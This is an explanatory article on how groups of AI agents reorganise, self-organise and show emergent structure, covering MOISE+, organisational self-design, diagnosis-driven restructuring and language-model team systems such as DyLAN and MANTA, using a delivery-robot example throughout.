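# How groups of AI agents form and change their organisation: reorganisation, self-organisation and emergence

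## What an agent organisation is and three ways it forms

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that share a task or an environment. An agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions, such as a warehouse robot or a language model that divides up software work with other models. The group's organisation is the pattern of who does which job, who can send messages to whom, and whose decision stands when two members disagree. Horling and Lesser (2005), in *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*, define it as the collection of roles, relationships and authority structures that govern a system's behaviour. They argue that every multi-agent system has an organisation, though it may be implicit and informal, and that no single type suits every situation. If they are right, a group whose circumstances change can end up with the wrong organisation,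 so it matters how the organisation can change while the agents keep working.

### Roles, links and authority

A role is a described function that an agent can fill, such as dispatcher, carrier or goalkeeper. *From Agents to Organizations* (Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel, 2003) defines a role by the requirements an agent must meet to take it, what the agent gains by holding it (permissions, for example) and what the agent then has to do. One agent can hold several roles, and several agents can hold the same one. Ferber and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the agents' minds, and they count an ant colony as an organisation just as much as a human company.

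Topology is the pattern of who can communicate with whom. Recent work on language models treats it as a directed graph. In *MOC* (2026), each node is an agent with an assigned role and a set of tools, and A<sub>ij</sub> = 1 in a matrix means that information flows from agent i to agent j. Direction matters because a robot that can only report to a dispatcher has a different position from one that can also receive orders. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists four typical forms: layered, where messages pass between levels; centralised, where they go through a hub; decentralised, where peers write to each other directly; and a shared message pool, where everyone posts to a common board.

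An organisation includes authority as well as the graph of who talks to whom, though much of the language-model literature comes close to treating the graph as the whole organisation. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compares a flat team with a hierarchical one that has the same roles and communication links, so the graph would be the same for both.

### The specification and its staffing

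When a company replaces its treasurer, the post of treasurer stays the same. An organisation of agents also has a part that stays the same when members come and go. Ferber and colleagues call this part the organisational structure, and they call an actual group that realises it a concrete organisation.

*Using the MOISE+ for a Cooperative Framework of MAS Reorganisation* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2004) makes the distinction between changing an organisation's specification and changing its staffing (which agent fills which role) precise enough to program. MOISE+ is a language for describing agent organisations. Its specifications have a structural part (roles, groups and the links between roles), a functional part (shared goals and the plans for reaching them) and a deontic part (what each role obliges or permits its holder to do). A set of agents that adopts a specification forms an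 organisational entity, which has its own history as agents join, take roles, commit to missions and leave. An agent that takes a vacant role changes only the entity's staffing, whereas someone who adds a new role to a group changes the specification.

This border depends on how an organisation is defined. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) defines an organisation of language-model agents as a tuple (R, μ, κ, ρ), where R is a set of roles, μ binds each role to a particular model, κ is the coordination mechanism and ρ assigns responsibilities. A team is an instantiation of that tuple. Because μ is part of the definition, replacing the language model in a role changes the organisation itself, whereas Hübner and colleagues would treat a new occupant of an existing role as a change in the entity.

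Many organisations have no specification. An observer can describe how an ant colony divides its labour, but the ants have no document to consult. Where a document does exist, it may be wrong. *Reorganisation and Self-organisation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Picard, Hübner and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a school, which may not work in the way its documents describe.

### Ten robots and a closed depot

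Suppose ten delivery robots serve a small town from a depot in the north. One morning the depot closes without warning, and parcels start arriving at a freight yard south of the river.

In the first case, explicit reorganisation, the robots work from a shared file that lists who holds each role, with one dispatcher, two sorters and seven carriers. An operator or the dispatcher robot notices that deliveries have stopped, compares a few alternatives and edits the file. The edit moves the sorting posts to the yard and gives two carriers a new role, bridge relay. The other robots read the new version and act on it.

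The robots can also self-organise, without the file or the dispatcher, by each following a few local rules. A robot with nothing to carry for ten minutes heads for the place where a neighbour last picked something up. A loaded robot hands its parcel to an idle one closer to the address. The first robot to find the yard draws its neighbours there, and within an hour some robots mostly shuttle over the bridge while others work the northern streets. The designers chose the rules so that the group would rebalance, but no robot has a representation of the new division of labour.

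For emergence, suppose the robots' rules cover only taking the quickest known street and avoiding collisions. At a narrow bridge, robots slow down behind the ones in front, and after a while the group crosses in convoys that alternate between southward and northward, each moving at the pace of its front robot. Nobody intended the convoys and no rule mentions them, yet the group now has a pattern in which the front robot is something like a leader.

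The last two cases can overlap, because "self-organisation" describes where a change comes from and "emergence" describes how the result relates to the parts (it is new at the level of the group). The relay pattern on the bridge in the self-organising case may well be emergent too, depending on how strictly one defines the word.

### A grid of four kinds of system

Picard and colleagues classify agent organisations along two axes. The first, which extends a distinction Lemaître and Excelente drew in 1998, is whether the system is agent-centred or organisation-centred. In an agent-centred system, the designer writes the behaviour of individual agents, and the organisation exists only as a pattern that an observer can see. In an organisation-centred system, designers or the agents themselves explicitly define an organisation to constrain what the agents do. The second axis is whether the agents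 are aware of their organisation, meaning that they hold some representation of it.

| | Agents unaware of the organisation | Agents aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-centred | Ant colony | Contract net |
| Organisation-centred | Software built with the INGENIAS method | MOISE+ robot soccer team |

Ants act on what is around them, and the colony's order results from how those actions interact in a shared environment.

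The contract net is a protocol for assigning work by bidding. As Horling and Lesser describe it, an agent that receives a task either does it or splits it up and announces the pieces to some of its peers. Interested peers bid, the announcer picks a winner, and the winner can either do its piece or split it up again. Several rounds of this produce a hierarchy of contractors and subcontractors that nobody designed. Picard and colleagues place the protocol in the "aware" column because the agents know whom they hired and who hired them, but none of them needs to see the whole hierarchy. As a result, their choices can be short-sighted, and an announcer may take a bidder that another agent needed far more.

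INGENIAS belongs to agent-oriented software engineering, a family of methods in which a developer first draws up an organisational model and then writes or generates the agents' code from it. The organisation is fully explicit in the developer's model but only implicit in the code by the time the agents run. Picard and colleagues are not quite consistent about what such agents can do. In one passage the agents know nothing of the organisation and simply comply with it; in another they can reason about it at run time but cannot modify it. Only the first description fits the column that contains this cell.

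Hübner and colleagues' simulated soccer team belongs in the remaining cell. Each player has a software layer that gives it access to the specification (the roles, groups and plans) and to its own obligations. The team can change its formation during a match by changing the specification.

Picard and colleagues caution that both axes are continuous and that real systems fall on the borders. A small change can move the delivery robots to a different part of the grid. With the shared file, they belong with the soccer team, but if a developer compiled that file into their code before shipping them, they would belong with INGENIAS. Robots that follow local rules belong with the ants, but they start to move towards the contract net once someone lets each one remember which neighbours reliably accept a handover.

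### Monitor, design, select, implement

The grid describes what kind of organisation a system has. To describe how one organisation turns into another, most of this literature uses a cycle of four phases. *An Organizational Self-Design Model for Organizational Change* (So and Durfee, 1993) was an early paper to set out this cycle.

Monitoring comes first. It requires some observable quantities, a formula that turns them into a measure of performance, and a condition for considering a change, typically a threshold. The difficulty is diagnosis, because a group can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with its organisation. Hübner and colleagues express this with four sets of behaviours. P holds the behaviours that would achieve the group's purpose, E those that are possible in the environment, S those that the structure permits, and F those that the shared plans cover. The minimal condition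 for a well-organised group is

E ∩ S ∩ F ∩ P ≠ ∅,

that is, at least one behaviour must be useful, possible, permitted and planned for. If E ∩ P is empty, no reorganisation will help. Should a flood take away the only bridge, the ten robots can edit their roles all day and still deliver nothing from the yard. If E ∩ P has members but S excludes them (the file forbids carriers to cross the river, say), a new structure is the cure. And if the structure permits them but no plan leads there, it is the plans that need work. A further split matters for the repair, as Picard and colleagues point out: the fault may lie in the specification or merely in the staffing, and a better dispatcher is a much smaller change than a new set of roles.

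The design phase produces alternative organisations. According to So and Durfee, these can differ in how the overall task is divided, which agent gets which part, who communicates with whom, how many agents take part and how they share resources, among other things. A system can look up candidates in a library of prepared organisations, but the library may hold nothing that fits the failure. It can also construct candidates on demand, but this is difficult because of what Picard and colleagues call the "hugeness" of the search space.

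Selection then scores the candidates, including the organisation already in place. So and Durfee work this out for a toy task, the addition of N numbers, where one can compute the answer exactly. Let τ be the time an agent needs per number and δ the time a message takes, with δ < τ. A single agent needs Nτ. A binary tree of agents, in which each one adds two numbers and passes the sum upwards, needs

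2δ(log₂N − 1) + 2τ log₂N.

For four numbers, the tree takes 4τ + 2δ and the single agent takes 4τ, so the tree is always slower. For eight, the tree takes 6τ + 4δ against 8τ, so it is faster only if a message takes less than half of τ. For sixteen, it takes 8τ + 6δ against 16τ and is always faster. The better organisation therefore depends on the workload and the speed of the network, even in a task this simple. Few real systems have such a formula. The soccer team has none, and its selector learns from the score instead.

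During implementation, the group has to move to the new structure without dropping its current work. Hübner and colleagues ask what an agent should do when its role no longer exists, and what happens to the commitments it made in that role. For example, a sorter robot may have promised to hold a parcel at the northern depot before its role was removed. The researchers' partial remedy is to make every proposal a step-by-step plan, so that whoever suggests a new organisation also has to decide the order of the changes, such as whether to add the new role before or after removing the old one.

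### Who runs the cycle

An explicit reorganisation can start outside or inside the group. A user or another system can watch the agents from outside and change their specification. Inside the group, one agent may do the whole job or several may share it. In the soccer team, one agent monitors, nine propose changes and one selects among the proposals. Picard and colleagues also describe a simpler arrangement, the predefined change, which is designed entirely in advance so that nobody needs to diagnose anything during the run. Their example is a team that agrees before kick-off to change its formation in the thirtieth minute.

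Picard and colleagues treat self-organisation as a decentralised and implicit form of the same process of detection and repair. Monitoring is local, so a delivery robot detects that it has been idle for ten minutes, but not that the team lacks a presence at the yard. Selection is also local, since the robot selects its next action rather than an organisation. The other two phases do not happen separately at the group level. No one designs or installs an alternative structure while the robots are running, and the new structure results from their combined actions.

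So and Durfee give individual agents a little more room for design. In their local version of the cycle, an agent assesses conditions in its own neighbourhood, considers alternatives for itself (taking on more work, shedding some or modifying what it does), then picks one and adopts it. This alters conditions for its neighbours, who may then change in turn, until an overall reorganisation emerges. So and Durfee place this version at one end of a continuum and, at the other, the version in which a single powerful agent redesigns everyone's work. They expect typical systems to show influences from both.

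### Different borders for the same words

Writers in this field agree much more about the phenomena than about the terms. Picard and colleagues use "reorganisation" only when someone explicitly manipulates the organisation, through a specification or something similar, and the agents are aware of its state and structure. They use "self-organisation" for a bottom-up process in which agents handle only local information and change the organisation indirectly. Coalitions of the contract-net kind fall somewhere between the two.

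*Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* (Abbas, Shaheen and Amin, 2015) defines "dynamic reorganization" as any change in a system's structure and behaviour that responds to an internal or external demand, including change through human intervention. Their companion paper, *Adaptive Agent-Based SCADA System* (2015), calls self-organisation "a special type of dynamic reorganization". A swarm that rebalances itself is therefore reorganising under their definition but not under that of Picard and colleagues, although both groups would agree on the facts about the swarm.

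In *Self-organization in multi-agent systems*, Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos (2005) define self-organisation differently again, as whatever enables a system to change its organisation while it runs "without explicit external command". This allows for control from inside the system, so they distinguish strongly self-organising systems, which have no explicit central control, internal or external, from weakly self-organising ones, which may have internal central control or planning. Their example of the weak kind is a termite nest, where the queen acts as the internal centre. She gives off a chemical whose concentration falls with distance, and as a result the arches all stand at the same distance from her.

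The distinction helps in interpreting claims about engineered systems. The SCADA paper (supervisory control and data acquisition, the software that oversees industrial plant) proposes groups of agents, each with a global supervisor. When working agents need help from another group, they signal their supervisor, which arranges for the two groups to share members. Abbas and colleagues count this as self-organisation because the working agents trigger the change and no outsider intervenes, but it is the weak kind. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues would not count it, because their treatment of multi-agent systems concentrates on the strong kind and requires decentralised control.

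Research on language-model agents has not settled what counts as self-organisation. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) applies "self-organizing" to agents that choose their own roles but act in an order that the experimenter sets.

Researchers disagree about how self-organisation and emergence are related. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues write that self-organisation often results in emergent behaviour. Abbas and colleagues write instead that self-organisation results from emergence, and that a self-organised system need not produce emergent phenomena. It seems safest to treat them as two properties that often occur together and to check for each separately.

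From here on, explicit reorganisation means editing a stated structure or its staffing, whether on outside orders or on the agents' own initiative. Self-organisation means a change of structure from within, at run time and without outside command. Unless the text says "weak", self-organisation refers to agents that follow local rules with no central controller. Emergence means that interactions between agents produce a coherent group-level pattern that is new relative to the individual agents. The soccer team is hard to classify because its agents rewrite their own specification mid-match, which also fits the broad definition of self-organisation. It counts here as explicit reorganisation because the agents change a description that all of them can read.

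## The case for reorganising through an explicit specification

If an organisation exists as a written description, people and agents can read it, trace a failure to one part and deliberately replace that part. Supporters of explicit reorganisation base their case on this, not on the idea that writing a structure down makes the agents better at their jobs. Once the structure is separate from the agents, it can be examined as a possible cause when the group does badly, alongside broken hardware and incompetent members.

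Hübner and colleagues add a reason concerning the agents' autonomy. Agents that have worked inside an organisation for a while know things about it that its designer did not, but they cannot use that knowledge if the organisation is fixed. The designer of a fixed organisation also has to get the amount of constraint right at the outset. If the structure and plans allow too little, a small change in the environment can leave the agents with no useful action they are permitted to take, and if they allow too much, the organisation gives the agents hardly any guidance. A specification that agents can edit can stay fairly tight, because they can change it when it fits badly.

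### From sensor networks to self-design

Later researchers trace the term "organisational self-design" to *The Use of Meta-Level Control for Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network* (Corkill and Lesser, 1983). A companion paper, *Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network* (Corkill and Lesser, 1984), defines it. The application was a network of computer nodes that tracked vehicles by sound. Each node picked up noisy data from a small area and could not interpret them reliably without information from its neighbours. The network could not depend on a central controller because it had to keep working when parts of it failed.

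Nodes that decide everything for themselves waste a lot of effort. The researchers had seen this with a three-node version of Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech. A node that had already solved its part of an utterance could not switch to other work, so it kept producing worse alternatives. A node with noisy data would quickly reach a wrong answer and send it to nodes with better data, which then lost time on it.

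Corkill and Lesser proposed giving every node the same high-level plan of which nodes are responsible for what. The plan contains only "ballpark" decisions that stay valid for some time, and each node works out the details. In their simulated vehicle-tracking network, each node stored its responsibilities in a data structure called the organisational blackboard. This recorded how important it was for the node to produce certain kinds of hypothesis about certain areas, or to exchange them with certain other nodes. Because the responsibilities were data and not code, a program could change them during a run.

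They also described how such changes might work in a simple hierarchy, where worker nodes report to one integrating node. If some workers are overloaded and others idle, the network can reallocate their responsibilities. An overloaded integrator can pass some of its authority down to the workers, and if the integrating task has become too hard, the hierarchy may need a middle level. Under organisational self-design, the network would detect such problems, find plausible alternatives and compare them with keeping its current organisation. In 1984 the simulated network ran, but the component that would redesign it did not yet exist.

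Ishida, Gasser and Yokoo applied self-design to production systems, which are programs made of if-then rules. In *An Organizational Approach to Adaptive Production Systems* (Ishida, Yokoo and Gasser, 1990), an overloaded agent splits so that its parts can work in parallel, and agents merge again when the load lightens, which frees hardware for other uses. *Organization self-design of distributed production systems* (Ishida, Gasser and Yokoo, 1992) treats splitting and merging as basic operations that change both the number of agents and the distribution of knowledge among them. To support these operations, it formalises "organizational knowledge", meaning knowledge of which interactions between agents are possible and which are necessary. An agent presumably needs this knowledge to split safely, because rules that depend on each other may end up in separate agents that must exchange messages.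 In simulations, the approach adapted to changing demands.

So and Durfee cite a 1991 paper by Gasser and Ishida as their example of bottom-up self-design, in contrast to Corkill and Lesser's global approach. The work is a borderline case of explicit reorganisation, because its agents respond to load in their own part of the system but do so using an explicit representation of how they depend on each other.

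### Four failures, two of which reorganisation can repair

The MOISE+ framework gives the clearest account of when a group's failure is due to its structure. It uses the four sets of behaviours introduced earlier: E contains those the environment makes possible, S those the structure permits, F those the shared plans cover, and P those that would achieve the group's purpose. Hübner and colleagues hold the purpose and the environment constant and distinguish four ways the group can fail.

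| Case | Can the environment accommodate a useful behaviour? | Does the structure permit one? | Can reorganisation help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | No | No | No |
| b | No | Yes | No |
| c | Yes | No | Yes, by changing roles, groups or links |
| d | Yes | Yes, but no shared plan leads to it | Yes, by changing the plans |

In the earlier example, a flood washes away the only bridge, so the delivery robots can't cross the river. They are in case b if their file allows carriers to cross and in case a if it forbids crossing. This matters once someone rebuilds the bridge, because robots in case a are then in case c, where they are physically able to cross but their file still forbids it.

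Someone who only counts deliveries cannot tell the four cases apart. A group can also meet the condition for being well organised, E ∩ S ∩ F ∩ P ≠ ∅, and still fail. The condition guarantees only that a good behaviour is available, and the agents may lack the skill to carry it out.

### A group whose job is to reorganise

Hübner and colleagues write that in most systems of the time, the reorganisation process was implicit in the code. They propose describing it in MOISE+ too, as a group with roles and obligations like any other, so that every agent able to read a specification can understand how changes happen and take part in them.

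The organisation manager runs the process and carries out the changes, and it has authority over all the other agents. The monitor watches the working agents, decides when a reorganisation is necessary and sends the manager a description of the problem. A historian records everything that happens to the organisation, such as an agent adopting a role, an agent committing to a mission or a new role being created.

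Once the monitor reports a problem, the manager invites designers. Some are experts who join only for the reorganisation, look at the organisation as a whole and are obliged to make a proposal. Others are ordinary members who know from practice how their own part of the organisation works, and they are permitted but not obliged to make one. A selector then picks one of the proposals.

Each proposal is a plan of changes, which lists the edits needed to turn the current specification into the new one. The edits add or remove elements such as roles, missions, obligations and groups. For the ten delivery robots, a plan might add the role of bridge relay, add a mission to carry parcels over the bridge, oblige bridge relays to commit to that mission, and remove the role of northern sorter. A plan can focus on the whole specification or on one part, such as a single role or a single scheme of goals.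 A designer can therefore change the team's goals without changing anyone's role.

### Learning to reorganise a soccer team

Hübner and colleagues built a team for simulated small-size robot soccer to test whether the framework could work in practice. The team had five player roles (goalkeeper, back, left, right and attacker), each with its own area of the field.

The monitor started a reorganisation every 24,000 simulation steps, or five times in each 120,000-step match. Nine designers, each with a fixed speciality, submitted proposals. For example, one always proposed larger areas for the players, another proposed a formation with one back, one midfielder and three attackers, and a third proposed different goals for the players. The selector could accept one of the nine proposals or leave the organisation as it was.

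The selector learned from experience which choice to make, by a method called Q-learning. It kept an estimate Q(s, a) of how well the rest of the match would go after choice a in situation s. The situation consisted of the score and the number of the reorganisation (first to fifth). The reward r was the number of goals the team scored after the change minus the number it conceded. At the next reorganisation, the selector updated its estimate:

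Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the choices a′ available in it. The learning rate α controls how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount γ controls how heavily later rewards count.

Suppose the selector tries the three-attacker formation at 0–0 and its estimate for that choice is still 0. The team scores once and concedes nothing, so r = 1, and the best estimate for the new situation is 0.5. With the experiment's initial learning rate of 0.2 and its discount of 0.9, the new estimate is

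0 + 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.2 × 1.45 = 0.29.

If the same choice leads to a conceded goal next time, and the best estimate for what follows is again 0.5, the value drops to 0.29 + 0.2 × (−1 + 0.45 − 0.29) = 0.122. A single bad spell lowers the estimate, but the estimate still reflects what the selector learned before.

The selector learned a good policy after about 480 of the 2,000 matches. It cannot have tried every sequence of choices by then, because ten choices at each of five points in a match allow 100,000 sequences.

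The learning curve is hard to interpret, though, because the selector sometimes chose at random in order to keep exploring. The probability of a random choice began at 0.5 and fell by 0.0001 per match, so at match 480 it was still about 45 per cent, and fewer than one match in ten would have followed the learned policy from beginning to end. The curve therefore probably understates how good the policy was. But the paper reports no comparison with a team that kept its best formation throughout, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required reorganisation during the match.

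The selector also learned to reorganise against only one opponent, the best team supplied with the simulator. Because the opponent never changed, the researchers left it out of the description of the situation. The monitor ran on a timer, which suits a learner that needs many trials, but it never had to detect a problem or identify which of the four failures had occurred. All nine designers were experts, so the experiment did not test whether ordinary members have useful knowledge to contribute. It did show that agents can rewrite their own specification during a match and learn which rewrite to choose.

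### Separating agents, links and objectives

*Towards formal semantics for reorganization* (Dignum and Dignum, 2006) uses temporal logic to define exactly what a reorganisation changes. In its model, an organisation at a given moment consists of a set of agents A, an ordering ≤ on those agents, a set of objectives D and a record of the current state. The statement a ≤ b means that agent a can ask or require agent b to produce some result. The record includes what each agent can bring about and what each agent is responsible for.

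There are three kinds of change, each with an operation for adding and one for removing. Staffing changes the set of agents, structuring changes the links in the ordering, and strategy changes the objectives. The operations can come from a designer outside the system or from agents that have the ability to carry them out. (The model also lets one compare costs, so that a system reorganises only if the change and the work after it cost no more than carrying on.)

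Their example is a simplified version of the Dutch gas market. A monopolist can give tasks to a trader, who can buy gas, a shipper, who can transport it, and a local manager, who can control the local flow. The objective requires all three abilities. When the government liberalises the market, the monopolist disappears. The three remaining agents still have the necessary abilities, but they can't achieve the objective because they have no links to each other, so none of them can ask another for anything.

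The formal description shows that the fault is in the ordering. Without it, someone who saw only that the gas had stopped might well have looked for a missing skill and hired a better shipper. Dignum and Dignum repair the fault by replacing the three agents with versions that can create links. The new local manager, for instance, can link itself to the trader and the shipper, make them responsible for buying and transport, and control the flow. The agents can then restructure the market while it runs.

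The authors call their definitions "fairly simple (naive)". For example, the definitions rule out a new objective that contradicts the existing ones, whereas a real organisation would have to decide which old objectives to revise.

### Diagnosing a structural fault

A formal model can locate a fault once someone has described the situation correctly. Horling, Benyo and Lesser built a system to find the fault from what the agents observe (*Using Self-Diagnosis to Adapt Organizational Structures*, 1999).

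The agents describe tasks in a language called TÆMS, as trees that break a goal down into actions and record how one action helps, hinders or enables another. Each agent has two versions of its tree. The subjective view contains everything the agent believes it could do. The conditioned view is a copy edited to reflect the agent's place in the organisation, and the agent normally plans from it. For example, a factory may know three suppliers of a material but have only one in its conditioned view. Adding a second supplier to that view changes the organisation.

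The diagnostic system has three layers. The first consists of symptoms, such as a missed deadline. The second consists of diagnoses, arranged in a graph called a causal model that leads from easily detected faults to more precise explanations. Confidence in each diagnosis can rise or fall as evidence comes in, and once it passes a threshold, the system proposes a reaction, the third layer, which is typically an edit to a conditioned view. For example, if an action failed because agents had not coordinated their use of a resource, the reaction might require coordination in future or remove the action. People can find out why the organisation changed by tracing the reaction back to the diagnosis and its symptoms.

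The system can also find waste when nothing has failed. In one example, two transporters deliver everything on time, but each works at half capacity. After the system diagnoses them as underloaded, one takes over all the work, with a slight delay, and the other is free when a new order comes in.

Horling and colleagues tested the system on four factories and four transporters. The routes had narrow passages that only one transporter could use at a time. Each factory had a quota until time 700, and from 700 to 1200 the whole group had to produce as much as it could. The researchers compared three runs. In the first, an arbitrary organisation stayed fixed. The second used diagnosis to change which transporter served which factory, and the third also let diagnosis change the transporters' choice of routes.

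For four of the five products, the average delay fell from 252–422 time units in the first run to 90–119 in the second. The fifth product happened to use lightly loaded transporters from the start, and its delay fell only from 94.5 to 88.4. Route changes helped most with the product that had the most components. Its delay had already dropped from 422.0 to 118.9, and the route changes reduced it to 99.6.

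These gains are large, but they are relative to an arbitrary organisation, which is easy to beat. The authors acknowledge that how poorly the first run did depended on the organisation it started with. A competent engineer might have found a fixed structure that did about as well, at least until the objective changed at time 700. The experiment shows that diagnosis can improve a bad structure, but it provides less evidence about whether the same is true of a good one.

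In the 1999 experiments, each agent ran its own diagnosis, and a change usually affected a small group of agents, although Hübner and colleagues later described this approach as centralised. An explicit representation of the organisation does not require one agent to hold all of it.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

Agents can also blame an organisation's specification for failures it did not cause. For example, a node in Corkill and Lesser's network that keeps reporting late might be responsible for too large an area, or its processor might be faulty. If the processor is faulty, giving half of the node's area to a neighbour may overload the neighbour and still leave the node late. Corkill and Lesser recognised this problem in 1984 and wanted a diagnostic component that could find bad coordination settings as well as hardware errors.

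Confidence thresholds help by stopping a single odd observation from triggering a change. The design also includes an effect monitor. According to a shorter version of the paper, also titled *Using Self-Diagnosis to Adapt Organizational Structures* (Horling, Benyo and Lesser, 1999), the monitor checks whether a change was successful. Neither version explains how it does this, which matters because several agents may edit their views at about the same time, and an improvement after one agent's edit may be due to another's. The component meant to choose among possible reactions was also unfinished and carried out every reaction the system proposed, so any wrong diagnosis that passed the threshold would have changed the organisation.

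A different response is to skip diagnosis, as the soccer team did. Its selector tried changes and tracked which ones worked, without determining why. This is attractive where trials are quick and harmless, as in a simulator. But a delivery service that needed 480 bad mornings to learn how to handle a closed depot would lose its customers first.

A wrong edit to a specification is easy to find and reverse because the plan of changes lists every step. But restoring the old text does not undo the effects of the wrong structure, such as parcels that went astray. In Dignum and Dignum's model, an organisation can never return to an earlier state, even one that is conceptually the same, because time has passed.

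### Too many possible designs

A correct diagnosis still leaves the problem of finding a better organisation. If each of the ten delivery robots can hold one of four roles, there are 4<sup>10</sup>, or just over a million, ways to assign the roles. The robots also have 90 possible one-way links between them, and since each link can be present or absent, there are about 10<sup>27</sup> possible topologies. Allowing new roles would add more possibilities.

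So and Durfee accept that covering all combinations of tasks and organisations is exponentially hard, and respond by studying only a few types that they can analyse exactly. Besides the binary tree of adders described earlier, they consider a flat organisation in which one agent hands out pairs of numbers to all the others and adds up the results. With δ again the time per message, τ the time per number and δ < τ, the flat organisation adds N numbers in

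2δ + τ(N + 4)/2.

For eight numbers, the flat organisation takes 6τ + 2δ and the binary tree takes 6τ + 4δ, so the flat organisation is always faster. For sixteen, the flat organisation takes 10τ + 2δ and the tree takes 8τ + 6δ, so the tree is faster if a message takes less than half of τ. A system given N, δ and τ can choose between the two without searching, but it will never discover a third type of organisation.

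Corkill and Lesser considered a "cookbook", a library with one prepared organisation for each expected situation. It has the same limitation, and its organisations may also be too coarse. According to Decker and Lesser (1993), in *Analyzing the Need for Meta-Level Communication*, no single organisation is best across environments, or even across individual problems. The nine soccer designers amount to a small cookbook of edits, which is more flexible because the team can combine edits during a match.

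Simulation can help compare the candidates. *Towards a simulation tool for evaluating dynamic reorganization of agents societies* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2005) proposes simulating different forms of reorganisation to decide whether to change and how. This helps more with choosing between candidates than with designing them, since someone still has to think of them.

Another solution is to let agents search locally, one link at a time. Kota, Gibbins and Jennings gave agents an explicit model of their organisation and let them adjust their own relations based on past interactions. In simulations, these organisations performed 70 to 90 per cent as well as an idealised central method for allocating tasks. The approach borrows its method from self-organisation while keeping the structure explicit.

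All these replies involve giving up on finding the best organisation, which seems right for most purposes. Corkill and Lesser had already argued that a network should aim for satisfactory performance, because working out the optimal activities would take far more effort than the gain was worth. They quote March and Simon's comparison between searching a haystack for the sharpest needle and searching for one sharp enough to sew with. The size of the design space is a serious objection to promising an optimal structure, but a weaker objection to looking for a structure that avoids a known fault.

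### Commitments under a deleted role

The third and least studied problem is that when an agent's role disappears from the specification, other agents' plans still rely on the promises it made in that role. Hübner and colleagues raised this problem in 2004 and wrote that they knew of nobody working on it.

Later in the same paper, they claim too much when they say the plan of changes solves the problems of implementation. The plan settles the order of the edits, but its steps change the specification and don't transfer unfulfilled promises from one agent to another. A carrier already driving to the northern depot to fetch a parcel will still find nobody there. The soccer test was unlikely to expose this gap, because a player who changes roles mid-match leaves few tasks unfinished.

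The same gap appears in the logic of Dignum and Dignum. Their operation for removing an agent deletes the agent and its abilities but, read literally, leaves in place the record of its responsibilities and any links to it. The departed monopolist would therefore remain responsible for the whole gas supply. In the worked example, the new organisation contains a new responsibility, held by the trader or the shipper or the local manager, but none of the listed operations creates it. Dignum and Dignum write it in directly, without specifying which of the three has to act.

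So and Durfee describe the final phase of a reorganisation as the transfer of each task to its new agent while the network goes on working. This moves the work, but third parties do not learn from it which agent to expect. A related problem arises when an agent breaks down and its roles stay in the specification unfilled. Picard, Mellouli and Gleizes (2005), in *Techniques for Multi-agent System Reorganization*, warn that such failures can lead to incoherence and deadlock, and propose that the remaining agents change their interactions or roles while the system is running.

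MOISE+ already has most of what it would need to handle open commitments better when a role is deleted. The historian records every commitment to a mission, so the manager could ask for a list of those still open under a role before deleting it. It could then let the holder finish, hand the commitment to another agent, or cancel it and notify everyone who was counting on it. The framework does not include this step, but adding it looks feasible. A group with no record of its roles and commitments would have no such list. The choice between the three options would still depend on the circumstances. If a depot closes without warning, the sorter may not have time to finish, and no other agent may be within reach of the parcel.

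## Language-model systems that redesign their team during a task

Language models have made explicit reorganisation much easier to build. Developers write a language-model agent's role as a prompt, a passage of instructions, and a link between agents is a rule about which agent's output the next one reads. A program can therefore turn a searcher into a verifier, or link it to a different agent, within seconds. A general language model can usually make a reasonable attempt at both searching and verifying, whereas a delivery robot needs the right hardware before new instructions can make it a sorter.

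Language models can also get around two problems that held back earlier systems. They can read a record of the work and describe what seems to have gone wrong, and they can propose a team for an unfamiliar task without searching through every possible team. The diagnosis or the proposal may still be bad.

### DyLAN: a trial, then cuts

An early example is DyLAN (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration*, 2023), which first chooses a team and then cuts members during the task.

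To choose the team, DyLAN lets a pool of candidates (a doctor, a lawyer, a programmer and so on) attempt the task over several rounds. Each agent rates the answers it received from the previous round. DyLAN then works backwards from the last round to calculate how important each agent was:

I<sub>t−1,i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> I<sub>t,j</sub> · w<sub>t−1,i,j</sub>

Here w<sub>t−1,i,j</sub> is the rating agent j gave to agent i's answer, so a good rating counts for more if agent j itself turned out to be important. DyLAN adds up each agent's scores over all rounds and keeps the few with the highest totals. During the real task, a separate language model ranks the answers and drops the weakest agents, and the run ends when more than two thirds of the agents agree.

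Liu and colleagues measured the effects of choosing a team before the task and cutting agents during it separately. Choosing 8 of 12 agents beforehand raised the success rate on a programming benchmark from 76.2 to 82.9 per cent and reduced the number of model calls from 23.0 to 16.9. On general-knowledge questions, choosing 4 of 7 agents raised accuracy from 69.5 to 70.5 per cent. Cutting agents during the task raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points on the same questions and by 1.9 points in mathematics, where all agents had the same prompt and there was no team to choose.

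The paper's headline gain of 25 points also comes from choosing the team, but it applies only to college mathematics, where accuracy rose from 40 to 65 per cent. The researchers used a fifth of the benchmark's questions, which leaves about twenty in that subject, so the gain is about five questions. The chosen team was an economist, a lawyer, a programmer and a mathematician.

DyLAN can only select agents from a prepared list. Later systems let a language model write new roles and links, and some train the component that does this.

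### MANTA: one repair after an audit

*MANTA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the agents that solve a task from a layer that organises them. In that layer, a language model acts as planner and reads the task and a "playbook" of lessons from earlier runs. It picks a pattern (a single agent, a star around a coordinator, a chain, a debate or a vote), a team of up to five agents and, if useful, a verifier or a nested subgroup. Ordinary code expands this plan into a full specification and checks it. The agents then work for one turn.

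An auditor then examines the record of the collaboration, using fixed checks and a language model to look for signs of trouble, such as two agents making the same change to an outside system, a branch that returned nothing, or agreement despite low confidence. The auditor never sees the correct answer. When the language model reports a new problem, it must quote the record word for word, and the system rejects any finding with an invented quotation.

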